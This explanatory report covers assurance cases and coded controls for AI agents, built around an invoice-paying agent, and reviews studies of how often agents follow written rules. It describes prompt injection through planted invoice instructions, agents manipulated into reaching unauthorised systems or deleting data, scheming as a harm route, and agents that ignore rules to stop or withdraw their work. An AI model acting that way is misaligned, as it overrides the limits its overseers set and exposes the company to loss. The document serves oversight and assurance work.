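# Assurance cases for AI agents whose controls are written as code: what evidence a risk committee can accept

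## Agents, controls written as code, and what a risk committee decides

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions, such as paying an invoice, changing a system setting or updating a customer's record. Organisations limit what their agents may do, and they increasingly write these limits as program code instead of rules that a manager can read. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. For an agent, the property is usually that it is acceptably safe for one particular job. A risk committee often decides whether to accept that argument, and its members are not required to be able to read code.

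### How an agent acts

A language model produces text one fragment at a time. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) identifies two properties that matter for checking such a system. The model draws each fragment at random from a distribution it has predicted, so the same input can produce different outputs. Its parameters do not change during use, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless other software feeds it back in.

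A model by itself can only produce text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its supplier invoices. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input: standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, and the text of the invoice. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool, here "pay supplier", and gives the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. An ordinary program reads the request, sends the payment to the bank, and adds the bank's confirmation to the model's input. The model then produces either another tool call or a closing message. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools or the harness cuts it off.

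Coded controls depend on this separation between proposing an action and carrying it out. *Agentao* (2026) describes a design in which the runtime software determines whether a proposed action goes ahead, how, and under what constraints. Each tool call has a stable identifier, so an investigator can later match the permission decision to the action and its result.

An organisation cannot always check a tool call before it runs, though. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer's software is usually notified of a call only after it has finished. Tool calls also differ in how much they show. A call to "pay supplier" includes an amount that a program can compare with a limit, but a call to "run this script" gives only the script's name. A check on the second call would catch very little of what the script does, since a single call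 of that sort can touch many files and contact outside services (*ActPlane*, 2026).

### Where a restriction can sit

Training is a powerful way for a model's developer to make a behavior more likely, but it does not guarantee that behavior. For example, Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with the company's own tool formats, and it promises that Claude calls those tools "more reliably" than a custom equivalent. A company that buys access to a model cannot read a trained restriction anywhere, and the restriction may change when the developer replaces the model.

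Written instructions are the second option. The organisation states its rule in ordinary language, and the harness gives it to the model. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) assembles the system prompt from modules, one of which holds safety and policy constraints. Software teams keep similar rules in plain text files alongside their code. Any manager can read such a rule and ask for a change to it, but its effect depends on the model. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents received a political persona through the system prompt, for or against immigration, and then analysed the same survey data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59% of the analyses that passed a methods review found a significant effect in the persona's direction. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, and with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, none did. The effect of a payment limit in the system prompt would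 also depend on the model.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes that anyone able to influence an agent's inputs can also steer how it interprets its task, for example by planting instructions in a document it retrieves. Invoices come from outside the company, so a supplier, or someone posing as one, can put any sentence into them.

A coded control runs outside the model, between the tool call and its execution, and it allows the call, blocks it, or refers it to a person. Some organisations write these checks directly into the harness. Others use a policy engine, separate software that decides each request by evaluating versioned rules in a formal language. *Sapien* (2026) describes one that tests every proposed call before it runs. When a call fails the test, the engine blocks it and returns a message identifying which argument failed which condition, along with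 that condition's source code. The model can then propose something else.

This is why the third location is enforceable in a way the other two are not. A planted sentence might lead the model to request a payment of £50,000, but it does not affect the comparison between 50,000 and 10,000. The guarantee holds only if every action with outside effects passes through the control, which engineers call complete mediation, and the control has the relevant facts at the time of each decision.

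Many rules can't be checked in code because the necessary facts are unavailable or the rules are too vague to compute. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) considers a purchasing agent with five requirements. One is human approval for purchases above €5,000, which suits a runtime check because the amount is known beforehand and the rule is precise. Another is that the ranking of suppliers should remain fair, explainable and contestable. This doesn't suit a runtime check, so Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audit and human review. Koch also doubts that filtering alone can usually make an agent with broad access to tools safe, and considers it better to withhold the tools.

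When a restriction is written so that software can enforce it, fewer people can tell what it is. *Sapien* is a strong example. Its engine generates a new policy from each user's request and compiles it into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. An engineer may well prefer a policy fitted to the task, but a committee would have no single text to approve and would have to assess the generator instead. Dykstra would have people settle the important limits in advance and record them as policy, including which actions need review first and which decisions nobody may delegate to an agent. That seems safer for a payment limit.

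### The invoice rule

The company with the invoice agent has taken the conservative course. Its board approved one written rule:

> No supplier may receive more than £10,000 without a second person's approval.

An engineer then wrote the coded control, which in readable form comes to five lines:

```
when the agent requests a payment:
    if payment.amount > £10,000:
        refer the payment to a second person
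    otherwise:
        allow the payment
```

The agent pays an £8,400 invoice immediately. Payment of a £14,200 invoice is held, the harness returns a pending status to the model, and the agent moves on to the next invoice.

Most directors could follow these lines, but real control code is usually harder to read. Even here, much of the meaning depends on other code. That code supplies `payment.amount`, which might come from the tool call or the accounting system, and might be in euros. It also determines who counts as a second person and what happens if that person never answers. Testing that the five lines run as their author intended can't show whether they forbid the same payments as the sentence above them.

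At this step it helps to follow Koch, who rewrites each control as a list of seven items: who acts, the kind of action, the resource, the condition, the decision, the evidence left behind, and who owns the control. The five lines cover the first five items. They leave out the record that the approval should produce and the person who answers for the control. For his own €5,000 rule, Koch suggests recording an approval token, the requester's identity and a timestamp, and keeping a log that nobody can alter. A committee can ask about the record and the owner without reading any code.

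### What the committee decides

A risk committee is a group of board members who oversee the risks that an organisation takes. Banking law describes it most clearly. *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, part of the European Union's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, requires significant institutions to have a risk committee whose members hold no executive post there. Members need enough knowledge and skill to understand and monitor the institution's risk strategy and risk appetite (the amount and kind of risk it is willing to carry). In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives banks and insurers in the FTSE 100 index as examples of firms that should have a board-level risk committee and a chief risk officer. Outside finance, the board generally decides whether to have a risk committee, as the Chartered Governance Institute's *Terms of reference for the risk committee* explains.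 In a manufacturing company, the audit committee or the full board may therefore do the same work.

Under the Directive, the committee advises and the board keeps overall responsibility. *Board committees*, guidance from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor, likewise states that committees support the board and "should not relieve the board of any of its responsibilities". So when a board delegates a decision about an agent to its risk committee, the committee decides on the board's behalf.

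A risk committee approves a specific use, such as paying invoices from suppliers already on the company's books, rather than the AI as a whole. It also approves a limit, here £10,000. The same supervisor's *Risk appetite, risk management and internal controls* asks that a statement of risk appetite be measurable and that employees throughout the business can readily understand it. The written rule meets that standard, but the code does not. Finally, the committee accepts whatever risk remains once the controls are in place, which is the hardest of the three to define. Dykstra's account of what an executive needs to know is a good start. It covers which unknowns the organisation is accepting, what accountability mechanisms exist, and which risks the organisation cannot pass to a vendor.

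Financial regulators have begun to bring these decisions to boards. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consulted on twelve sound practices for adopting AI. The first four concern the governance that informs whether to adopt a technology, how, and at what scale, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The final version, published in October 2026, is voluntary. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) summarises a case from it in which testers at a large life insurer found that they could manipulate agents into attempting to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The same month, Singapore's central bank issued guidelines for all financial institutions that take effect in October 2027, as Xinhua reported in *Singapore issues AI risk-management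 guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Under the guidelines, institutions are expected to have clear accountabilities for AI risk. They remain accountable when they buy an agent from someone else, according to the headline of CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

The committee sees almost none of this directly. Management builds the agent and proposes its use. Risk staff, the "second line", challenge the proposal and monitor the result. Internal audit, the "third line", checks independently whether the controls work. Brooks Macdonald, a wealth manager, reports in its *Annual Report and Accounts* that the committee reviews the firm's internal controls with a quarterly update from the chief risk officer, oversees the second line's assurance work and considers the third line's results. The Hinckley and Rugby, a British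 building society, tells committee members in its terms of reference, *Risk Committee*, to give due regard to internal audit's advice on the control framework and to stay alert to the need for outside experts.

A chain like this is only as reliable as the information that enters it. If management bases its paper on a summary produced by the agent's own software, and risk staff then summarise that paper, the committee receives a well-presented assertion. Dykstra gives the example of an agent that writes a software patch, generates the tests for it, summarises the results and certifies that they suffice, which he calls a polished form of self-attestation. The Directive provides some protection. It requires the risk function to be independent of the operating business, and nobody may remove the function's head without the board's prior approval. The committee itself also determines the nature,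 amount, format and frequency of the risk information it receives, so it is entitled to insist on test results that an auditor can reproduce, instead of a slide reporting that testing went well.

### The vocabulary of an assurance case

An assurance case is one such format. It comes from safety engineering, where regulators in fields such as aviation, railways and medical devices may withhold a certificate until the argument for a system's safety satisfies them. When the property at issue is safety, it is called a safety case. The alternative is to prescribe a process and trust that following it will produce a safe product. An assurance case requires the operator to argue the point for a specific use in a specific environment, since a vehicle may be acceptably safe on a road and unsafe on rough ground. The claim is what the operator asserts, for instance that the invoice agent cannot pay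 a supplier more than £10,000 without a second person's approval. The evidence is the facts or results offered in support, such as a test in which the control referred every payment above the limit. The argument explains why that evidence is enough for that claim. In this example it must also cover payments that never reach the control, because the test does not. A defeater is a specific reason why the claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence might fail. For example, a reviewer might discover that an engineer gave the agent a login to the bank's website to save time during a system migration. The five lines of code are as correct as before, but the claim has lost its support until someone withdraws the login or puts a check in front of it.

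## How an assurance case for an agent is put together

The bank login that an engineer gave the invoice agent is one defeater against one claim. A full assurance case for the same agent may contain dozens of claims, so engineers lay out the argument as a tree to show readers which claims depend on which. The claim that the committee will accept or reject is at the top, smaller claims below support it, and the evidence is at the ends of the branches.

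### Two notations for the same tree

Two notations for such trees are in wide use, and both date from the 1990s. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) comes from the University of York. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) takes its name from its three parts. The two differ mainly in vocabulary: a claim in CAE is a goal in GSN, an argument step is a strategy, and a reference to evidence is a solution. GSN diagrams show goals as rectangles and strategies as parallelograms, with further symbols for context and assumptions. Written out as text, part of the invoice agent's case might look like this in GSN:

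```
Goal: no payment above £10,000 leaves without a second approval
  Context: configuration 14, January to March 2027
  Assumption: the bank carries out only the payments it receives
  Strategy: argue over each route by which the agent can move money
    Goal: the "pay supplier" tool always calls the control
      Solution: test report 7
    Goal: the agent's other tools cannot reach the bank
      Solution: list of the agent's tools and logins, 4 January
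```

Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, part of the manual for a program that draws these diagrams, defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". In this fragment, nobody has checked the bank's own systems. A director who can't read code can still see that and ask about it.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional association, maintains Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as a standard through its Assurance Case Working Group. Since version 3 of the *GSN Community Standard* (2021), an author can object to any element of the tree by drawing a counter-goal against it, and can mark that element as defeated.

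### What Assurance 2.0 adds

A tree can look complete even if its author never explains why the lower claims are enough to support the higher one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) observe in *Assurance 2.0* that in current practice the lower claims often only suggest the higher one. They propose a stricter method in which each step is deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true as well.

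This usually takes an extra claim, which they call a side claim and other authors call a warrant. In the fragment above, the two lower goals rule out an unchecked payment only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank, such as a login that belongs to no tool. Under Assurance 2.0, the author has to write "these are all the routes" as a claim and find evidence for it. If nobody can, the author adds a dummy side claim that something is missing and leaves it visibly unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow only five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, splitting a claim into parts, replacing it with an equivalent claim, calculating it from other claims, and attaching evidence to it.

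Evidence has to do more than agree with a claim. It should also be unlikely if the claim is false. Among the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is one by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the control handled 500 test payments correctly. A reviewer judges that correct code would produce this result with probability 0.95 and faulty code with probability 0.19. The measure is then 0.76 divided by 1.14, or about 0.67, which is well above zero, so the result counts as real support. The reviewer then learns that all 500 payments were in pounds, but the doubt is about other currencies. Code that mishandles euros would pass a test in pounds as often as correct code would. Both probabilities are now 0.95, so the measure is zero and the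 test does not support the claim that the control handles other currencies correctly.

Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into the formula and accept "low", "medium" and "high" instead. A director can use the idea without arithmetic by asking whether the test would have given the same result if the control were broken.

They also want authors to search for defeaters and record them in the case. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, as with the tests in pounds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a bank statement showing an unapproved payment of £14,200. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the top claim has no support until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

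The case ends with a statement of confidence. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence from four perspectives: the logic of the argument, its probability, how it stands up to challenge, and the risks that remain. They have good reason not to rely on a single number. Their 2020 paper cites a study by Graydon and Holloway of twelve methods for calculating confidence. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples supplied by each method's inventors and got implausible results from all twelve methods.

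### The case for the invoice agent

For the invoice agent, the top claim might read:

> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, the agent, in configuration 14, pays invoices from suppliers already on the company's books. The chance that any supplier receives more than £10,000 without a second person's approval is below 1 in 1,000. Wrong payments within that limit cost the company less than £20,000 in total.

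The top claim specifies a use, a period and a tolerated risk, and the committee has to choose the figures. "Configuration 14" refers to a configuration record that lists the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools, control code and settings to which the evidence applies. Five claims support the top claim, and each has at least one plausible defeater.

| Short name | Claim | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
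| Right rule | The code expresses the rule that the board approved. | The rule limits what a supplier receives, but the code looks at one payment at a time. Two payments of £6,000 to one supplier both go through. |
| Correct code | The code does what its specification requires for every input. | A supplier writes £14,200 in the German style, as 14.200,00. The control reads 14.2 and allows the payment, and the bank sends £14,200. |
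| Complete mediation | Every payment passes through the code. | The agent has another tool, which uploads a file of payments to the bank, and nobody connected it to the control. |
| Same code | The running code is the code that the reviewers read. | During a year-end backlog, an engineer raised the limit on the live server to £50,000 and forgot to restore it. |
| Tolerable remainder | What the code leaves to the model stays within the tolerated loss. | All the test invoices were genuine. None contained a planted instruction to send £9,800 to a new account. |

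"Right rule" and "correct code" are separate claims because a program can carry out the wrong rule perfectly. "Tolerable remainder" is a different sort of claim from the rest. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-based claims, which depend on restrictions that designers build around a model, from intrinsic claims, which depend on the model's own behaviour. The £10,000 limit is control-based. Within the limit, the model still decides which supplier an invoice belongs to and whether the company has already paid it. The control code does not check those decisions, so a payment of £9,800 to a fraudster complies with the rule.

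The top claim follows only if all five claims hold, along with a side claim that they cover every way the agent could cause a loss. If "same code" fails as the table describes, the live server compares each payment with £50,000, and the £14,200 invoice is paid without a second approval. The evidence for "right rule" and "correct code" may be excellent, but it concerns a program the company no longer runs. The top claim could still turn out to be true if no large invoice arrives before the period ends on 31 March, but the evidence no longer supports it. The committee's approval should therefore lapse until someone restores the limit and shows that it is back in place.

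An independent second barrier would make the case less fragile. The company could instruct its bank to refuse any transfer above £10,000 from the agent's account unless two people sign. A single large overpayment would then go through only if both the control and the bank's check failed. This benefit depends on the two not sharing a weakness, but they do share one, because two payments of £6,000 would pass both.

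Doubt accumulates across the five claims. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each claim if the steps are deductive and the claims are independent. Five claims at 95% give 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To be 95% confident in the top claim, the company would need about 99% confidence in each of the five. If the claims aren't independent, a cautious reader can add up the doubts instead, and five doubts of 5% leave at least 75% confidence. The 1 in 1,000 in the top claim is the risk the company asserts, while the 77% is how confident it can be that the assertion is right.

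### A worked case for a robotics company

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) develops a much larger case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people. The company wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products. A team of four worked on the scenario over twelve weeks, mainly to try out a method for assessing whether decision-makers understand what they approve.

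The top claim is that the agent, including any updates to it, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. Testing alone would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the risk is this low at 95% confidence. The team divides the permitted risk among the ways harm could arise, such as scheming, where the agent secretly and intentionally pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's.

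```
Unacceptable harm                     under 1 in 10,000
  through human malice                under 1 in 20,000  (separate case)
  without human malice                under 1 in 20,000
    through the agent's mistakes      under 1 in 40,000  (separate case)
    through the agent's scheming      under 1 in 40,000
      by way of product code          under 1 in 40,000
      by other routes                 no figure yet
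```

A layout like this lets a reader check whether the shares of risk add up, and they don't yet. Barrett and colleagues give the product-code route the entire allowance for scheming, so any risk from the other routes, such as an agent diverting money from the finance system to buy computing power, would push the total over the allowance. They state that they have yet to set the routes' shares. Three quarters of the permitted risk, including all the risk from the agent's honest mistakes, is left to separate safety cases outside the project.

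For the product-code route, the team argues three things: the agent lacks the ability to scheme, physical limits on the robot prevent injury even if bad code reaches it, and the review process catches harmful code before it enters the product. The inability argument came from Google DeepMind's own safety case for Gemini 2.5. It did not transfer well, because DeepMind's argument was about use inside Google under Google's oversight, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. Barrett and colleagues expect to remove this argument from any later version.

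The DeepMind case also included a warrant that oversight which works for human employees would work for an AI system. The team withdrew it because it contained no quantity and no measurement could count against it. They now claim that the review process will stop at least a specified share of the harmful changes that testers plant in the code. The claim assumes an adversary who writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and has read the whole review process. The team has not yet set the share, but an experiment could prove the new claim wrong.

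The top claim covers updates because any change to the model version, the software around the model or the agent's permissions stops the agent from merging code into the product until the agent passes a new round of tests. It may still propose code in the meantime. This condition does not affect code already in customers' robots. For those robots, the team relies on the physical limits, audits and recalls, and treats the remaining risk as residual.

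The case can't support deployment, because the evidence doesn't exist. Every item of evidence for the review process is marked "To be gathered". Some of the eighteen listed defeaters are serious and still open, such as the possibility that the agent acts faster than its overseers can respond. The list also records that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 figure or assessed confidence in it.

The team therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether the head of product development should pay for the controls and the evidence. The company can reverse that decision later, and the case has to show only that the top claim would follow if the controls worked and the results came in as hoped. However, nobody has compared the cost of the controls with the benefit of the agent, which a sensible funder would want to see. Diagrams for funding and deployment decisions look much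 the same, so a committee should establish early on which kind it has.

### A template, and a critique from safety engineering

Few companies could spend twelve weeks on an argument of this kind for every agent. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offer a reusable template. They first reviewed 112 studies, whose authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without saying whether anyone had established that the baseline was safe. Many cited tests without stating how independent, recent or repeatable they were. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release. Anyone using the template must declare the threshold or baseline, the quality criteria for the evidence, and the events that require a new validation.

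The template's top claim for a system change is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a named update. Whoever writes the case supports this claim with a change-control procedure, a comparison with the previous version, indicators that stay within preset limits, and a record of who approved the result. The invoice company could use this part of the template almost unchanged.

An assurance case can have every field filled in and still be a weak argument, as Lee and colleagues' own example shows. In a government pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score each tender. Tenders have no agreed right answer, so the researchers measured consistency. On 200 synthetic tenders, the pairs with an AI reviewer were inconsistent 2.8% of the time and the human pairs 3.0%. The researchers conclude that the new process is no worse. But a difference of 0.2 percentage points is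 less than half a tender out of 200, and two reviewers can agree on a bad score. In the statistical part of the argument, the researchers also treat the 2.8% rate as if it were the difference between the two processes when they compare it with a 5% tolerance.

Lee and colleagues also accept a wider range of arguments than Bloomfield and Rushby. They allow an author to argue that a system is safe because it resembles one with a good record, although they warn that such analogies weaken as the systems become less alike. Assurance 2.0 would require a supported side claim that the differences don't matter. That claim is hard to support when a vendor replaces the model under the invoice agent. The persona experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues gave different results for two versions of Claude, so resemblance between versions is weak support.

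A more fundamental criticism comes from York, where GSN began. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines the safety cases that researchers have proposed for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Most of these cases concentrate on the moment of release and in effect argue that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only one step among many.

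Their alternative, drawn in GSN, starts from the events that could cause harm and, for each one, covers measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. A company that buys its model can't do this for the model's training, but it can for everything it builds around the model. In the invoice case, engineers would list the ways of overpaying a supplier before they chose the agent's tools, and they might then never install the tool that uploads payment files. Encouragingly, RobotCorp's team narrowed the agent's use to product development and added controls because the first version of the argument failed.

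### The paperwork objection

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that only confirm what their authors already believed. Charles Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint in 2009, in his official review of the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. He warned that starting a GSN argument from the goal "acceptably safe" can lead its authors towards a conclusion they have already assumed. The safety case then becomes a "self-fulfilling prophesy" and hides the gaps it should expose. He also criticised consultants for producing charts that were yards long and had become an end in themselves. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

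Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues, as Feakins and colleagues report, that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because safety cases harm people's reasoning. But developers could run a million test payments through the "pay supplier" tool and learn nothing about the tool that uploads files. Someone has to ask what the tests leave out, and they can start from a written argument.

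Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), who support Assurance 2.0, concede in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that the people who judge a case are fallible and prone to confirmation bias. Their remedy is to make the search for defeaters part of the assurance work and to give some of that search to outsiders. Bloomfield and Rushby note that external reviewers are a good defence but usually arrive late. They suggest that a different team write a countercase, which is an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. That team needs only one defeater that holds, whereas the original team must deal with every serious one.

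The evidence that this works is still limited, but the RobotCorp trial offers some. After holding its own session to think of defeaters, the team compared the case with British government guidance on human insiders who betray their employers. The comparison revealed dangers that the case had left out, including an agent that manipulates employees and an agent that gives an outsider access to company systems. The trial also shows that authors can miss problems in their own work. Barrett and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a case becomes coherent only because someone has narrowed the system's boundary. They report no such problem in RobotCorp's case, even though most of the permitted risk lies in safety cases that others have yet to supply.

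Identifying defeaters can also become a formality, especially if anyone counts them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure written x|y, where x is the number of defeaters a team has resolved and y is the number it has identified. A team that resolves nineteen trivial objections but not a fatal one can report 19|20. A committee would learn more from reading the unresolved objection and asking whether anyone outside the project proposed any of the twenty.

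Internal audit could write the countercase for the invoice agent. Its top claim would be that a supplier can receive more than £10,000 without a second person's approval. The auditors could try to show this in a copy of the live system by splitting an invoice, uploading a payment file or looking for a limit that someone forgot to restore.

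## Experiments on whether agents follow written rules

The £10,000 limit is in code, but most of what the invoice company wants from its agent is in the system prompt. Suppose the prompt includes this rule:

> Do not pay an invoice if the supplier's bank details have changed since the last payment. Refer it to the accounts team.

Any director can read this written rule, and it addresses a real danger, since a fraudster posing as a supplier has to provide a new account number. Management might offer the rule to the risk committee to support "tolerable remainder", the claim about what the code leaves to the model. The rule's value depends on how often the agent obeys it. In 2026 several research groups measured how often agents obeyed other written rules, mostly using agents that write software.

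### Compliance in software projects

The harness loads a software team's rules from a context file, often called AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared such files with what agents did. They collected 6,541 commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that three commercial agents had made in 268 public repositories, and had a language model write a small checking program for each instruction. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, the agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Hardly any instruction therefore had a compliance rate near the 59.8% average, and an auditor who finds that an agent obeys a few instructions has learned little about whether it obeys the others.

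These figures are rough. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and about a quarter had just one, so they could only score 0% or 100%. The split remained when the researchers dropped instructions with fewer than five relevant commits. A more serious problem is that only 67 of the 94 checking programs they inspected by hand correctly tested what the instruction required. Some programs were too strict and others too lenient, and the net effect on the figures is unknown.

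Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test called SWE-CC, reported in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*. They turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules and wrote a checking program for each, although 64% of these programs only approximate their rule. Four models, each in two harnesses, worked through 500 tasks under two conditions, for 8,000 runs. When the agents had to look up the rules themselves, they followed 51.8% to 63.8% of the rules that applied. The same agents produced working code in 74.6% to 94.4% of runs, so a company that tests only whether the code works would miss most of the violations. About half of the violations in successful runs, such as not running the tests before committing, could be detected only from the record of the agent's steps.

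### Whether the agent reads the rule

In SWE-CC, the prompt included the location of the rules and an instruction to read them first. Agents tried to fetch the rules in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved at least some of the text in 12.6%. When the researchers put the rules in a single local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, but compliance rose by less than nine percentage points on average, to between 56.9% and 71.2%.

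The file made the most difference where a project's rules differed from what the agent does by default. Compliance with commit conventions, which vary between projects, rose from about 60% without the file to nearly 90% with it. Compliance with language style only rose from about 84% to 85%, presumably because the models write that way anyway.

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) ran tasks without the rules to try to separate obedience from habit. Twelve models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of rules that went against their usual behaviour. Another model scored most of these results, so small differences mean little, but every model did worse on the rules that went against its usual behaviour. If the invoice agent tends to query changed bank details anyway, a good test result may be weak evidence that it is following the instruction in its prompt.

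### How the wording changes the result

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of one rule, which required the agent to put a short marker comment in every Python function it added or modified. The wordings were a direct instruction, a direct instruction with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify a Python function…") and a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without the comment…"). The researchers ran each version three times on 86 tasks from 10 repositories. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which every added or modified function had the comment.

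| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Conditional | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prohibition | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The board's payment rule ("No supplier may receive…") has the same form as the experiment's prohibition, which Sonnet 5 followed in about one session in six. The rate may be different for the payment limit, because the experiment tested only one sentence for each wording and its rule had no consequence for anyone. Still, the results show that two sentences a director would treat as equivalent can have very different effects, and that the better wording for one model may be the worse one for another.

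The scoring was strict, in that a single omission failed the whole session, and this matters when comparing these rates with others. An agent that adds the comment to each function with an independent probability of 0.97 will complete a ten-function session without an omission only about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). Strict scoring is appropriate for payments because the committee's claim is about *any* supplier.

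Compliance may also decline over long sessions. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used a similar marker in 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The length of the context file, the position of the rule, the number of files and a contradictory instruction made no detectable difference to compliance. But the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote, although the decline was uneven and McMillan had not set out to look for it. The marker never appeared in sessions without the instruction, so in this study the instruction clearly caused the behaviour.

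### Rules about manner

It is easy to check whether a function has a comment, but many rules in system prompts concern manner, such as "be cautious with unusual invoices". In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited an agent with both kinds of rule. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, and had guided people through career reflection exercises in a randomised trial. The researchers coded all 17,930 turns of its conversations with 185 participants.

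The agent mostly followed rules that anyone could check by counting. In the trial's second study, 72% of its replies kept to a two-sentence limit, and 98% of sessions had the scripted ending. The same prompt included instructions not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, but the agent praised participants in 51.7% of turns and challenged them in 1.2%. The rate of challenges was 1.1% in the first study, where the prompt had not asked for them.

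However, the agent did not always follow rules that could be checked by counting. The first prompt allowed one question at a time, but about 40% of turns contained several. It also required at least fifteen responses from the participant, but only 7% of sessions reached that number. Compliance with the length limit fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. The figures for challenges are less certain than the rest because the two human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge.

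Nepal and colleagues suggest rewriting rules about manner so that someone can check them, for example as "at most one affirming clause per turn". They promise only that somebody will notice if the agent breaks the new version, not that the agent will obey it. Someone can already check the invoice company's rule about bank details, unlike "be cautious with unusual invoices".

### Rules that add a step and rules that demand restraint

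Whether an agent follows a rule may depend more on the action required than on the rule's wording. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested four agents on 106 software problems from 49 open-source repositories that have rules about AI. The study covered four kinds of rule. Two required an extra step, either running the project's required checks or disclosing the use of AI. The others required the agent to hold back, either by contributing nothing because the project bans AI or by leaving a particular step to a human. When an agent broke a rule, the researchers sent it one message that named the rule and asked it to correct the violation.

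| Rule | Compliance unaided, by agent | Violations put right after one message |
|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 55–97% |
| Make no contribution | 0% | 0–23% |
| Leave the step to a human | 0% | 0–33% |

The zeros in the first column arose partly because the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But when the researchers quoted the ban in a file that the harness loads automatically, three agents still never refused, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs. When told to withdraw its finished work, GPT-5.5 kept it in all 30 cases. Yang and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping.

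The samples are small, so finding no refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 11.6%. The result on leaving a step to a human, which is the closest match to a second person's approval, comes from nine or ten runs per agent.

*Harness-IF* suggests the opposite, since more of its failures involved rules that require action. The two results are compatible if agents have difficulty with rules that make them leave a task unfinished. An agent can obey a limit on function length and still finish its task, but if the task is to contribute to a project, obeying a ban on contributions means leaving it unfinished.

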